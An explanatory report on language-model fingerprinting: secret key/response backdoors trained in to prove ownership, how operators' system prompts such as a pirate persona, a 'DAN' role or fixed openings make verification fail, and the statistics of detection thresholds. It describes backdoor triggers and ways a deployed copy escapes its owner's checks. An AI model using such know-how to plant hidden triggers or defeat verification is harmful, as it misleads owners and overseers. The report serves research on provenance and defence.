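# Do fingerprints and backdoors in language models survive system prompts and persona instructions?

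## What is a model signature, and how does an owner check for one?

A model signature is any behaviour that lets an observer recognise a particular language model, or uncover something hidden in it, from the text it produces. Developers can add one by training the model to give a fixed, unusual answer to a secret question, then putting that question to any service they suspect of running a copy. Attackers can similarly train in a harmful behaviour that appears only after a chosen word or phrase. Both methods rely on a learned link between an input and an output. Companies that deploy language models usually put instructions before the user's message, such as what tone to take or which character to play, and these instructions may change the output on which the signature depends.

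Disputes over who made a model give developers a reason to want a signature. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2024. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model that a business partner's employee had leaked. In the other case, the makers of a model named Llama3-V withdrew it and admitted that they had built it on another group's work without proper credit. Anyone could examine the files in both cases, but an owner has far less evidence when a copy runs behind a paid service.

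### What the owner can and cannot see

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual situation. A developer, here called the owner, publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, under a licence that forbids commercial use. Somebody else takes the weights, perhaps alters them, and sells access through a web interface. The owner can only send messages to that interface and read the replies.

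Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe the constraints on an owner checking for a signature and the changes a service's operator can make. The owner cannot inspect the weights, pays for each question, may face a limit on the number of questions, and needs a result that outsiders can reproduce. The operator can retrain or compress the model, filter its inputs and outputs, and write a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message. (Papers also call this a meta-prompt or a prompt wrapper.) The owner neither sees nor controls the system prompt.

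A system prompt may have nothing to do with hiding a stolen model. For example, one that Gloaguen and colleagues test only specifies which company is deploying the model. Two common kinds matter here. A persona instruction gives the model a character or role, such as "Please act as a teacher" (from Xu and colleagues). A style instruction sets the tone, format or opening words of answers, such as requiring every reply to begin with "ANSWER:".

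Even with access to the weights, an owner cannot reliably tell whether one model descends from another just by measuring the distance between them, because heavy retraining can move a model further from its parent than an unrelated model is. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports such distances from Meta's Llama 2. One lightly retrained descendant was at a distance of 0.7, but Llemma, another descendant, was at 189, further away than the unrelated model Amber at 145.

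Fingerprinting a model is different from watermarking text, although the two share techniques and researchers have often used the names interchangeably. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a passage's wording, used to tell whether a given model wrote it, and checking for it takes only the text. A fingerprint is a signature used to show that a deployed model derives from a particular original, and the owner normally has to query the model to find it. In their survey, Xu and colleagues classify methods by this purpose rather than by technique, so a watermark can serve as a fingerprint. For example, Gloaguen and colleagues train a model to show a bias in its word choice only when it deals with one domain, such as French. The survey also distinguishes intrinsic fingerprints, which researchers find in an unaltered model, from those that someone has to train in.

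### Keys, responses and triggers

The trained-in kind usually consists of pairs. The key is the secret input that should call up the signature, and the response is the answer that the model learned to give to it. (Some researchers, Gloaguen and colleagues among them, call the input a query and the answer a key.)

In computer security, such a pair is called a backdoor, a trained behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input appears. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that activates the backdoor. In a classic attack, the attacker inserts the rare token "cf" into training examples that all carry the same label, such as film reviews marked as positive, hoping that the trained model will label any review containing "cf" as positive. A fingerprint key is a benign trigger, and Russinovich and colleagues describe their own scheme as a benign form of backdoor.

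The token "cf" is a small feature that can sit inside any text, whereas a fingerprint key, in most schemes, is an entire message that the model has memorised word for word, and the model gives the response only when it receives the whole message.

There are two main kinds of key. A random key is a string of random tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A natural key reads like an ordinary question or sentence. Random keys are easier for a model to memorise and hardly disturb the rest of its behaviour, but an operator who screens incoming messages for gibberish can block them. Natural keys pass such a screen, but the trained response to the key competes with whatever the model would otherwise have said.

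### One key on its way through a service

Instructional Fingerprinting, introduced in a 2024 paper of that name, is a very simple scheme that uses ten keys. Each key contains a scrambled string drawn from classical Chinese, the Japanese names of Pokémon characters and arbitrary entries from the model's vocabulary. All ten have the same response, ハリネズミ, the Japanese word for hedgehog. For every key, the developer adds five ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, so that the model does not start producing nonsense, and trains it on the resulting 60 examples. Doing this for a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 takes less than a minute on a single data-centre processor.

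The wording around the scrambled string affects how well a key survives further training. The plainest key is the string followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". In a smaller Llama 2 marked this way, only 44% of the keys still worked on average after further training on other people's data with all the weights open to change. A second form embeds the string in a conversation, with a request to decrypt it. When this form was combined with training that scored the model only on its answer, all the keys survived on the three datasets tried. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* recommends the conversational form for models that the owner can reach only through an interface. A variant with an extra trained component kept more of the plain keys, but verification then requires the suspect model's weights.

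Suppose the owner types one of the conversational keys into a suspected service whose operator has added no instructions. Software on the server inserts the message into a chat template, the fixed markers that separate system, user and assistant text in a model's input. The template for this scheme follows that of Vicuna, an early open chat model. The input opens with a stock description of a chat between a curious user and a helpful assistant, followed by a label for the human side, the request to decrypt, the scrambled string, a hint that this is a fingerprint message, and a label that opens the assistant's turn. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the service picks one, appends it and repeats the step. Training has made the fingerprint response extremely probable after this exact sequence, so the service replies that the message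 is ハリネズミ.

Now the operator adds a persona instruction, such as one that Russinovich and colleagues use in their tests, "You are an AI assistant that always answers like a pirate." The owner types the same key and the template puts the same labels around it, but the full sequence never occurred in the fingerprint training. The pirate sentence now comes before the key and affects every probability the model computes for its reply. The fingerprint training makes the hedgehog response more likely, while the model's general training, on many more examples, makes it more likely to do what the system prompt asks. The model could give the plain response as before, the same response with an "Arr" in front, or a pirate-style remark that the key makes no sense. A model without any fingerprint might also give that last reply. In the tests by Russinovich and colleagues, the pirate sentence defeated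 the fingerprint in every model whose training had not included varied system prompts.

If the expected response is missing, the owner therefore cannot tell from a single question whether the service runs a different model or runs this one behind a system prompt that interferes with the response. One remedy is prompt-augmented training before release. The developer trains the model on each key many times, with different system prompts but always the same response. The other remedy is to change how the owner counts responses.

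### What to measure

Recall is the share of keys that still produce their response. If seven of ten do, recall is 70%.

Fingerprint strength is the probability that the model gives to the response tokens, averaged over the keys. If a response has several tokens, their probabilities are multiplied, so two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81. Strength registers damage that recall misses, and the two measures can fall by very different amounts. If a one-token response has a probability of 0.6 and the next most likely token has 0.3, a service that always picks the most probable token will give the response every time. If a system prompt changes those probabilities to 0.4 and 0.5, strength on that key falls by a third, but recall falls to zero. A service that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities would still give the response four times in ten.

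An owner who receives only text cannot measure the fingerprint's strength directly, but can repeat the query if the service samples its responses at random. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* simulated this by running each of twelve retrained models ten times at a moderate level of randomness, and average recall ranged from 87.5% to 100%. Russinovich and colleagues measure effort as the number of trials needed for a 99% chance of at least two different correct responses. If that number exceeds 1,000, they treat the model as having no fingerprint.

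The fingerprint success rate (FSR) is the share of whole verification attempts that end in "this is the model". Gloaguen and colleagues run the owner's entire procedure five times in each setting and average the outcomes, so an FSR of 0.4 means two successes in five. FSR can differ widely from recall, which is the share of keys that work. They test Instructional Fingerprinting with eight keys and accept a single hit, so a model on which one key always works and the other seven never do has a recall of 12.5% and an FSR of 100%. However, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* and the survey by Xu and colleagues both use "FSR" to mean recall.

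All these figures depend on what counts as a match. Instructional Fingerprinting requires the model's reply to equal the response exactly. Chain and Hash, the scheme of Russinovich and colleagues, requires only that the reply begin with the response. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) compares only the first token in its main experiments. The most lenient test would accept the response anywhere in the reply.

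If the operator requires answers to start with "ANSWER:" and the model complies before it gives the correct fingerprint response, a check at the start of the reply records a failure, while a search through the whole reply records a success. Searching the whole reply is safe when the response rarely appears by chance. The Japanese word for hedgehog meets that condition. Four models that carried this fingerprint wrote 2,000 free passages each, and the word appeared only once in total. Chain and Hash uses everyday phrases such as "Sure" and "Absolutely", which any chatty model may use somewhere in a long reply, so checking only the opening words keeps accidental matches rare.

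### Two correct answers out of ten

Chain and Hash uses ten keys in its standard verification and a list of 256 short responses. A cryptographic hash, a function whose output nobody can steer or predict, assigns a response to each key. Its input includes all the keys and all the responses, so changing any key changes the assignments of all the others. This guards against a dishonest claimant who studies someone else's model and then presents its usual answers as a secret chosen in advance.

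The rule for a verdict is that at least two of the ten keys must produce their response. If each key works with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of reaching two is

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9,

where the first subtracted term is the chance that no key works and the second the chance that exactly one does. At p = 0.9 the result exceeds 0.9999. At p = 0.1, when a system prompt has wiped out most of the fingerprint, it is still about 26%.

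Two other rules show how forgiving this one is. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* sets its threshold for a claim at 100% in most experiments, because its best variants regularly reached that level. Gloaguen and colleagues, as mentioned, accept one of eight.

| Chance that each key works | All 10 of 10 | At least 2 of 10 | At least 1 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
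| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| 0.3 | under 0.00001 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | practically 0 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

A rule that requires every key to work would miss the model about two times in three, even when nine keys in ten work. Losing half the keys barely affects detection under the lenient rules.

A lenient rule raises the risk of false accusations, which depends on p, the chance that an unmarked model gives the right response by luck. Russinovich and colleagues assume p is 1 in 1,000. Their measurements support this, since the average probability of the assigned responses before fingerprinting was at most 4.8 in 10,000 across four models. With p at 0.001, the same formula gives a false-positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000. The rate grows roughly with the square of p because a false accusation requires two lucky matches. If p were 1 in 100, an owner using this rule would accuse about 4 in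 1,000 innocent models.

The assumption that the keys are independent may also be wrong, because the same system prompt acts on all ten, and a prompt that ruins one is likely to ruin others. On a service that always picks the most probable token, repeating the test gives the same result. If exactly one of the ten keys works behind that operator's prompt, the chance of reaching two is zero, not 26%. The 26% applies when each key has an independent one-in-ten chance of working on each test, as it may on a service that draws tokens at random.

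On such a service, an owner who tries every key seven times, and counts a key as correct if it works at least once, raises the chance of detection at p = 0.1 from 26% to about 99%. This also raises the false-positive rate from 4.5 in 100,000 to about 2 in 1,000, because an unrelated model gets seven chances to match each key. The owner therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance and include it in the calculation.

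### Four hundred out of a thousand

By contrast, Nasery and colleagues use a great many keys, 24,576 in one experiment. They do this partly because proving ownership may expose the keys, which an operator can then filter out. Their Perinucleus fingerprinting uses natural keys and plausible but uncommon responses. To make a fingerprint, the owner gives the original model the opening of a sentence and ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The owner skips the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks the response at random from the next three. One key ends with the statement that proteins "play a vital role", and the response continues with "as enzymes", where most writers would have written "in".

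Such responses do less damage to the model than random words would, but an unrelated model is more likely to produce them by accident. The owner picks one of the three candidates at random, and any token an unrelated model produces can match at most one of them. As long as the draw stays secret, the chance of an accidental match is therefore at most 1/3 for each key. This is far higher than the 1 in 1,000 of Chain and Hash, and two matches out of ten would prove nothing, but the owner can compensate by using enough keys.

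The argument uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1. It puts the probability that a sum of M such quantities exceeds its expected value by s or more at no more than exp(−2s²/M). Let each quantity be 1 if an unmarked model happens to match a key and 0 if it does not. With k candidates per response, the expected number of matches is at most M/k. If the owner claims the model at m matches, the excess s is at least m − M/k, and so

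false-positive rate ≤ exp(−2(m − M/k)²/M).

An owner with 1,024 keys, three candidates and a tolerated false-positive rate of 0.001 needs at least 401 matches, or 39% of the keys. The expected number of matches by chance is at most 1,024/3, or about 341.3. The exponent must reach the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.91, so (m − 341.3)² must be at least 6.91 × 512, or about 3,537. The number of matches, m, must therefore exceed 341.3 by about 59.5, which gives 401 after rounding up.

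An owner can still identify a model if 623 of its 1,024 keys fail. Nasery and colleagues trained 1,024 keys without a prompt wrapper and then tested them with one. The model gave the expected response to 55.1% of the keys, or about 564. Although this is a poor result for memorisation, it is overwhelming evidence of the model's identity, because the probability that an unmarked model would do as well is below 10^−40.

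The more keys an owner has, the smaller the share that must match. By the same bound, an owner with ten keys would need all ten to match, one with 100 would need 52, and one with 4,096 would need 1,485, or 36%. The bound is cautious, because real models seldom match as often as it allows. In tests on six fingerprinted and fourteen unrelated models, Nasery and colleagues found that ten keys already gave a good trade-off between missed and false detections. Asking a thousand questions is also cheap, since Gloaguen and colleagues put the cost of their own thousand-question test at about $0.20.

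A large set of keys also makes the chance of detection drop more sharply as keys fail. Under the rule of two in ten, the decline is gradual. With 1,024 independent keys and a threshold of 401, an owner whose keys each work with probability 0.45 will succeed almost every time, but one whose keys work with probability 0.35 will succeed only about three times in 1,000. An operator's prompt that lowers recall from 45% to 35% would therefore almost always prevent detection, while a drop from 90% to 80% would not affect the result.

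If fewer than one third of the keys match, the guarantee fails. Adding more keys cannot restore it, because the required share falls toward 1/3 but never below it. Russinovich and colleagues saw recall for this scheme fall below 10% under pirate-style prompts. Drawing from ten candidates instead of three would lower the threshold to 162 matches out of 1,024, and Nasery and colleagues found no loss in model quality with up to ten candidates.

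## How much recall is lost under an unfamiliar system prompt?

A fingerprint trained without varied system prompts can keep all of its keys or lose every one, depending on the operator's system prompt. Two research groups tested existing schemes, and both found that Instructional Fingerprinting failed on every model when the prompt told the model to talk like a pirate or to discuss only the weather. Their results differ for milder prompts and for Perinucleus fingerprinting, partly because the groups trained and scored the same schemes differently.

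### Seven prompts from Microsoft

Russinovich and colleagues tested their fingerprint keys with seven system prompts. They counted a key as working only if the reply began with the trained response, so a model cannot pass under some of the prompts if it obeys them.

| Kind of prompt | Instruction | Could an obedient reply begin with the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | "You are a helpful AI assistant." | Yes |
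| Manner | Always answer courteously | Yes |
| Role | Always answer like a pirate | Yes, if a pirate might say it |
| Role | Be an assistant named DAN, with a snarky tone | Yes, if DAN might say it |
| Fixed opening | Begin with "I am a helpful AI assistant." | No |
| Fixed opening | Begin with "ANSWER:" | No |
| Restricted topic | Discuss only the weather and refuse all else with a set sentence | No |

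Failures under the two fixed openings are therefore weak evidence of lost recall. Failures under the courteous, pirate and snarky prompts are better evidence, because an assistant following any of these prompts could still open with "Sure" or "Absolutely", two of the responses on the Chain and Hash list.

The group first tested Chain and Hash trained without the varied system prompts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, fingerprint strength was moderate under some prompts, such as the plain-assistant one, and zero under others. The fingerprints failed in every model under the pirate and weather prompts. Leaving out the varied prompts also weakened fingerprints in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model.

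In the worst cases the owner would have needed at least 1,000 trials, the point at which Russinovich and colleagues treat a model as unmarked. A trial here must mean one pass through all ten keys, since they report successes after a single trial and success requires two different correct responses. If each key works with the same small probability p on every pass, the chance that a given key has worked at least once after 1,000 passes is 1 − (1 − p)^1000. For a 99% chance that at least two of the ten keys have worked, this must be about 0.504, so p is about 7 in 10,000. This is close to the 4.8 in 10,000 measured before fingerprinting, so a model at the cutoff is hard to tell from one that was never fingerprinted.

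For comparison, the group put ten Instructional Fingerprinting keys into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The fingerprint worked well without a system prompt and with the plain-assistant prompt. Its strength fell below 0.04 under the courteous prompt and below 0.0001 under each of the other five.

The figure for the courteous prompt may exaggerate the damage. Strength is the product of the token probabilities, and in this scheme's conversational form the response is a whole sentence, "Based on my fingerprint, the message is: ハリネズミ". If a response has fifteen tokens and each keeps a probability of 0.8, its strength is only 0.035. Yet a service that always picks the most probable token would still produce the entire sentence, and recall would be 100%. A strength below 0.0001 is much harder to explain this way, because the fifteen tokens would need a typical probability of about 0.54 or less. More likely,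 the model starts its reply with different words.

Perinucleus fingerprinting, trained with the default settings of its public code, had 100% recall on the same model under the plain-assistant prompt but less than 10% under prompts such as the pirate one. Turning on an option that uses the chat template raised recall under these prompts to about 90%, but the resulting model no longer followed its system prompt reliably on ordinary questions. Some of the recovered recall may therefore come from the model getting worse at following any system prompt, which an operator could notice.

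### The same schemes on three other chat models

Gloaguen and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested Instructional Fingerprinting and Perinucleus on Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, both from Meta, and on Qwen2.5-3B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number before the "B" gives the size in billions of parameters. They used eight system prompts:

- Acknowledge: acknowledge the user's question first, then answer in detail.
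- Reason: reason about the question first, then answer in detail.
- Advertise: name the company running the assistant first, then answer.
- English: answer only in English, whatever language the question is in. The group included this one to attack its own scheme, which relies on French.
- Robot and OAI: two leaked system prompts of OpenAI's GPT-5, for its "Robot" personality and its standard one, without the parts about tools.
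- Pirate: "Talk like a pirate."
- Weather: "Only answer weather-related queries."

The table gives the FSR over five complete verification attempts. "IF" stands for Instructional Fingerprinting and "PN" for Perinucleus.

| System prompt | IF, Llama 1B | IF, Qwen 3B | IF, Llama 8B | PN, Llama 1B | PN, Qwen 3B | PN, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
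| Reason | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Advertise | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| English | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| OAI | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Pirate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Weather | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Random sampling cannot explain the failures. Without these prompts, both schemes scored 1.0 on all three models at low, medium and high randomness. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) also detected both schemes on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.2-3B at every temperature they tried, though they made only one verification attempt per setting.

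For Instructional Fingerprinting, the content of the prompt matters more than its length. The four words "Talk like a pirate" defeated the fingerprint on all three models, while the two GPT-5 prompts left it intact on both Llamas. The wording of a prompt also doesn't reliably predict whether a fingerprint will survive. Instructional Fingerprinting's response contains Japanese, which violates the English prompt, yet the fingerprint still scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Perinucleus has English keys and responses, which already comply with that prompt, but its FSR was zero on two models.

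The two schemes' scores are not directly comparable, because Instructional Fingerprinting needs only one of its eight keys to work, while Perinucleus needs about 401 of 1,024, or 39%. If a system prompt cut recall to 30% under both schemes and keys worked independently, Instructional Fingerprinting's FSR would be about 0.94 and Perinucleus's would be practically zero. Some of Instructional Fingerprinting's advantage in the table therefore comes from its more lenient rule.

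With Perinucleus, a score between 0 and 1 means recall was close to the threshold. Over 1,024 keys, random sampling typically changes the number of matches by 16 or fewer between attempts, so an FSR of 0.4 or 0.8 means recall was within about five percentage points of 39%. Llama 1B under the Advertise prompt and Llama 8B under the Pirate prompt had such scores, so both had lost more than half their keys. Scores of 0.0 and 1.0 show only whether recall was below or above the threshold.

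### An unexplained result on Llama 8B

On Llama 8B, Perinucleus scored zero under Acknowledge, Reason, Advertise and English, but 0.8 under Pirate and 1.0 under Weather, Robot and OAI. This is surprising because milder prompts should do less harm. Gloaguen and colleagues do not explain it. They say only that the existing schemes almost always fail under the adversarial prompts.

Their matching rule might explain part of it. They require an exact match with the trained reply, so one extra sentence at the start causes a failure, and Acknowledge, Reason and Advertise all tell the model to do something before answering. Pirate and Weather don't specify an opening, so a model that had memorised its replies firmly could ignore the prompt and pass. The high scores are also consistent with the 90% that Russinovich and colleagues measured with the chat-template option, since the ETH group had adapted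 Perinucleus to chat models. But the English prompt doesn't specify an opening either, and its score was zero.

Llama 1B has nearly the opposite pattern. It scored 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 1.0 under the four prompts where the larger model scored zero, and zero under the other four (Robot, OAI, Pirate and Weather). If the two Llamas' scores for those last four were swapped, each model would be consistent across prompts, with the small one nearly always passing and the large one always failing. Those four prompts belong to a supplementary experiment, so a clerical error is possible, but nothing in the paper confirms one. Until someone repeats the test, these scores are poor evidence that a pirate prompt does less damage than a polite one.

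### Why figures for one scheme disagree

Published results for Perinucleus under an unfamiliar prompt include recall below 10%, of 55.1% and of about 90%, and FSRs from 0 to 1. Several differences in method contribute to this spread.

The type of model is one difference between the set-ups. Nasery and colleagues, who invented Perinucleus and saw recall fall from 99.2% to 55.1%, worked mainly with a base model, which continues a text and has not been trained as a chat assistant. Gloaguen and colleagues note that Perinucleus and Instructional Fingerprinting were both designed with base models in mind, and report having to adapt them for chat. Russinovich and colleagues' two figures, below 10% and about 90%, come from the same chat model with only the chat-template option changed. No other set-up choice has a documented effect this large.

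Recall also depends on the length of the response. In their main experiments, Nasery and colleagues use one-token responses and check whether that token is the model's most probable next token. In the ETH version, the uncommon token is the third in the reply, and the model generates the rest by always taking the most probable token. One example, about the land under the United Nations headquarters, is several sentences long. If each token independently had a 98% chance of staying the same under a system prompt, a one-token response would stay the same 98% of the time, but a fifty-token response would match exactly only 36% of the time, which is below the threshold for a verdict. Real replies may match more often, because a model that has started a memorised passage correctly tends to continue it correctly.

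The ETH rule is also stricter than necessary. Its threshold of 401 allows for lucky matches on one key in three, which suits one-token responses. But an unmarked model would hardly ever reproduce several sentences containing a deliberately uncommon word, so 300 exact matches would be overwhelming evidence of the model's identity. Under the rule, they count as a failure, so there may be a good deal of usable evidence even where the table shows an FSR of zero.

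The ETH group may have applied this rule more leniently than its description suggests. Perinucleus on Llama 1B still scored 1.0 when another model translated every reply into Chinese and back before the check. The translation should have destroyed almost all exact matches on long replies.

The groups also trained the scheme differently. Nasery and colleagues mixed the keys with 25% ordinary data and repeatedly moved the weights back towards those of the original model. Gloaguen and colleagues describe a 75% data mix and do not mention adjusting the weights this way. If 75% is the share of ordinary data, keys made up a smaller share of each round of training, and their models may have learned them less firmly.

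The measures differ as well. *DNF* (2026), which presents another fingerprinting scheme, also uses "FSR" to mean recall. Sun and colleagues report a single yes or no for each setting. If recall is 38% and the rule requires 39%, the result is 38% under the *DNF* definition but zero under the other two definitions.

Finally, models differ in how well they learn a fingerprint. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Perinucleus keys into three models and tested them without further changes or an added system prompt. The success rate was 88.2% on Llama3-8B and 88.6% on Llama3.2-3B, but only 10.4% on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. If these rates are shares of working keys, as they appear to be, the Qwen3-8B result is below the one-third that the scheme allows for chance matches, and the model's owner could not claim even an unmodified copy. A low score under a system prompt is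 therefore hard to interpret without the same model's score when no prompt is used. The ETH results give that comparison only as an FSR. Qwen2.5-3B's FSR of 1.0 without a prompt could represent recall of 99% or 45%, and the recall lost under Acknowledge would be very different in each case.

### One prompt acts on every key

A shared system prompt can make all of a model's keys fail together, which violates the independence assumption behind Russinovich and colleagues' detection rates and trial counts. In the ETH tests of Instructional Fingerprinting, three models received eight keys in each of five attempts under each of the Pirate and Weather system prompts. None of the 240 questions produced the fingerprint response. Under the Acknowledge and Reason prompts, all 30 verification attempts with the same keys succeeded.

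An owner who uses the average success rate of keys to predict detection can overestimate how many stolen copies they will find. Suppose half of all operators use harmless prompts, under which each key works 95% of the time, and the other half use prompts under which no key ever works. The average success rate is then 47.5%. If detection requires at least two correct responses out of ten, an owner using this average expects to detect 98% of stolen copies. They will actually detect 50%, because they will miss every copy run by the second half of operators.

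Statisticians who survey people in groups, such as households, have the same problem and use a standard correction. If n observations all have a correlation ρ with one another, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations when estimating an average. In the example, two keys behind a randomly chosen operator's prompt both work with probability 0.5 × 0.95², or 0.451. Independent keys would both work with probability 0.475², or 0.226. Dividing the difference by 0.475 × 0.525 gives a correlation of about 0.90. Ten keys are then worth about 1.1 independent ones, and so are 1,024. Adding keys cannot raise detection above 50%.

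Real prompts are not always so extreme. The wrapper that Nasery and colleagues used left roughly half the keys working. Extra keys help the owner under a prompt like that, but not under one that removes the response altogether.

The shared prompt has less effect on false accusations. Suppose an innocent operator instructs an unmarked model to open every reply with "Sure", which is on the Chain and Hash list of 256 responses. All ten replies begin with the same word, but the hash assigned the responses without regard to that prompt, so each key has a 1 in 256 chance of having "Sure" as its response. The chance of two or more such keys is about 7 in 10,000, which is small but about fifteen times the 4.5 in 100,000 that the owner would calculate from ordinary behaviour. The bound for Perinucleus does not change, because no operator's prompt can influence the owner's secret draw of responses.

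### Models and prompts without a test

No published test of these baselines under system prompts appears to cover a model released in 2026. Papers from September 2026 still use older models. Sun and colleagues use Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, both from 2024, and the newest model Hong and colleagues use is Qwen3-8B, from 2025. Hong and colleagues compare several existing schemes after retraining, merging and compression, but they apply system prompts only to their own scheme. The largest model in the Microsoft and ETH tests has 13 billion parameters.

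Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also seem to be untested. The nearest substitute is the ETH group's Reason prompt, which tells an ordinary chat model to reason first. Instructional Fingerprinting survived it on all three models and Perinucleus on one. For a true reasoning model, the result would depend partly on whether the service shows the intermediate steps. If it does, a check of the reply's opening words fails even when the fingerprint response appears later. If it hides them, the check could still succeed, but the model would have written a long passage between the key and the response.

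The Robot and OAI prompts are the only production prompts in these experiments, and the ETH group removed their sections on tools. Commercial services often add tool descriptions, passages from a document store or records of earlier conversations. Xu and colleagues warned in 2025 that text an agent retrieves and adds to a prompt could interfere with a fingerprint, and they called for tests in such systems. None of the experiments on these baselines includes retrieved text.

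The Microsoft and ETH groups tested fifteen prompts in total, which they chose to illustrate particular difficulties. They did not sample from the prompts that operators use, so their results can identify prompts that defeat a fingerprint, but we can't use them to estimate the share of real services on which it would fail.

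## Why does a system prompt change the answer to a memorised key?

Fingerprint training raises the probability of the response after the key alone, not after a system prompt followed by the key. In the notation of Nasery and colleagues, x is the key, y is the response, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of

−log p(y | x)

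over all the keys as small as possible. Each term is zero when the response is certain and grows as the response becomes less likely. If s is the system prompt, the service's reply depends on p(y | s, x), which appears nowhere in the sum.

Both probabilities come from the same weights, so raising one will often raise the other to some extent. But many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. For example, one setting gives the response wherever the key appears in the input, while another gives it only when the key comes straight after the opening of the chat template. These two differ only on inputs outside the training data, and the developer has no control over which one training produces.

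Developers also try to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Russinovich and colleagues penalise the fingerprinted model when its token probabilities on ordinary questions differ from the original model's. Following system prompts is part of a chat model's ordinary behaviour, so a carefully made fingerprint leaves the model just as likely to adopt a persona, such as a pirate, when a system prompt tells it to.

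### How "Arr" can overtake a response at 99%

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Adding 10 to one token's logit therefore multiplies that token's result by e^10, or about 22,026, before the division.

In an invented example with no system prompt, the one-token response to a memorised key has a probability of 0.99, "Arr" has 0.0001, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.0099. A persona instruction then adds 10 to the logit of "Arr" and changes no other logit. This multiplies the weight of "Arr" before normalisation by e^10, or about 22,026, which raises it from 0.0001 to 2.20. The weights now total 0.99 + 2.20 + 0.01 = 3.20, so the probability of the memorised response falls to 0.99/3.20, about 0.31, and that of "Arr" rises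 to 0.69.

A service that always picks the most probable token will now start every response with "Arr". If the service samples tokens instead, an owner with ten such keys would still get at least two correct responses about 86% of the time, assuming the keys work independently.

The response stops being more likely than "Arr" once the prompt adds more than ln(0.99/0.0001), or 9.2, to the logit of "Arr". Firmer training would widen that margin. If the response started at 0.9999 and "Arr" at 0.000001, the margin would be 13.8, and the same pirate prompt would leave the response at 0.98. An owner who tests the model without a system prompt would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.99%, so a fingerprint strength close to 100% is a poor guide to how well the fingerprint will work behind an operator's prompt. Developers don't always train for the wider margin. Nasery and colleagues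 stop when the training loss falls below 0.005, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.995.

A real system prompt changes several logits at once. A pirate prompt, for example, raises the logits of "Ahoy" and "Avast" as well as "Arr". It may also lower the logit of the memorised response, because the model never learned to give that response to the key in this context. If the response's logit falls by 3 while that of "Arr" rises by 10, the response's probability falls to about 0.02.

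### Displaced, delayed or refused

In the pirate example, a competing style displaces the start of the fingerprint response. The model then computes its next token with "Arr" already in the reply, which the fingerprint training also never included, so it is hard to predict whether it will go on to give the response or continue as a pirate. If the service samples its outputs, an owner can try the key several times. The owner can also loosen the matching rule to accept a response that follows a short interjection, but this doesn't help if the model never gives the response.

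A required opening such as "ANSWER:" may only delay the response. Writing o for the opening, the probability that the model produces the opening and then the response is

p(o | s, x) × p(y | s, x, o).

Both factors can be close to 1. The fingerprint is then intact, and only the start-of-reply check fails. The owner can find this out by first asking a few ordinary questions. If every answer begins with the same words, the owner can remove those words and check what comes next. The response can then still match by accident in only one place. This method doesn't help when the second factor is small, which can happen because the model learned to give the response at the very start of its turn.

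When the operator forbids a key's topic, the model may refuse with a fixed sentence that contains none of the memorised response. A more lenient match will not help then, and neither will asking again if the model refuses almost every time. The owner can check whether the service also refuses harmless questions about cookery in the same words. If it does, its refusal of a key is not evidence that it runs some other model, and the result should count as inconclusive. Keys on a permitted topic might get through, and Russinovich and colleagues note that a developer can write natural keys for a chosen domain. Random keys have no topic, so a service restricted to the weather is likely to treat all of them as off-topic.

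The Microsoft and ETH groups' figures do not separate displacement, delay and refusal, but publishing the replies would.

### Why random keys may resist better than natural ones

Russinovich and colleagues found that random keys still worked when they cut the number of system prompts used in training to six, while natural keys needed more. They suggest that the model overfits to the random tokens, so it gives the response to that exact string regardless of the surrounding prompt. This is a hypothesis, as they did not examine the model's internal activity to test it.

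The logits suggest another reason, which is compatible with theirs. The trained response to a natural key already competes with an ordinary answer, and a system prompt can promote a version of that answer in its own style. For example, a model told to act as a pirate can answer a question about Jupiter's atmosphere in pirate speech. A random string has no ordinary answer, so the system prompt has fewer strong alternatives to promote. It can still promote replies that fit any input, such as "Arr" or "I don't understand".

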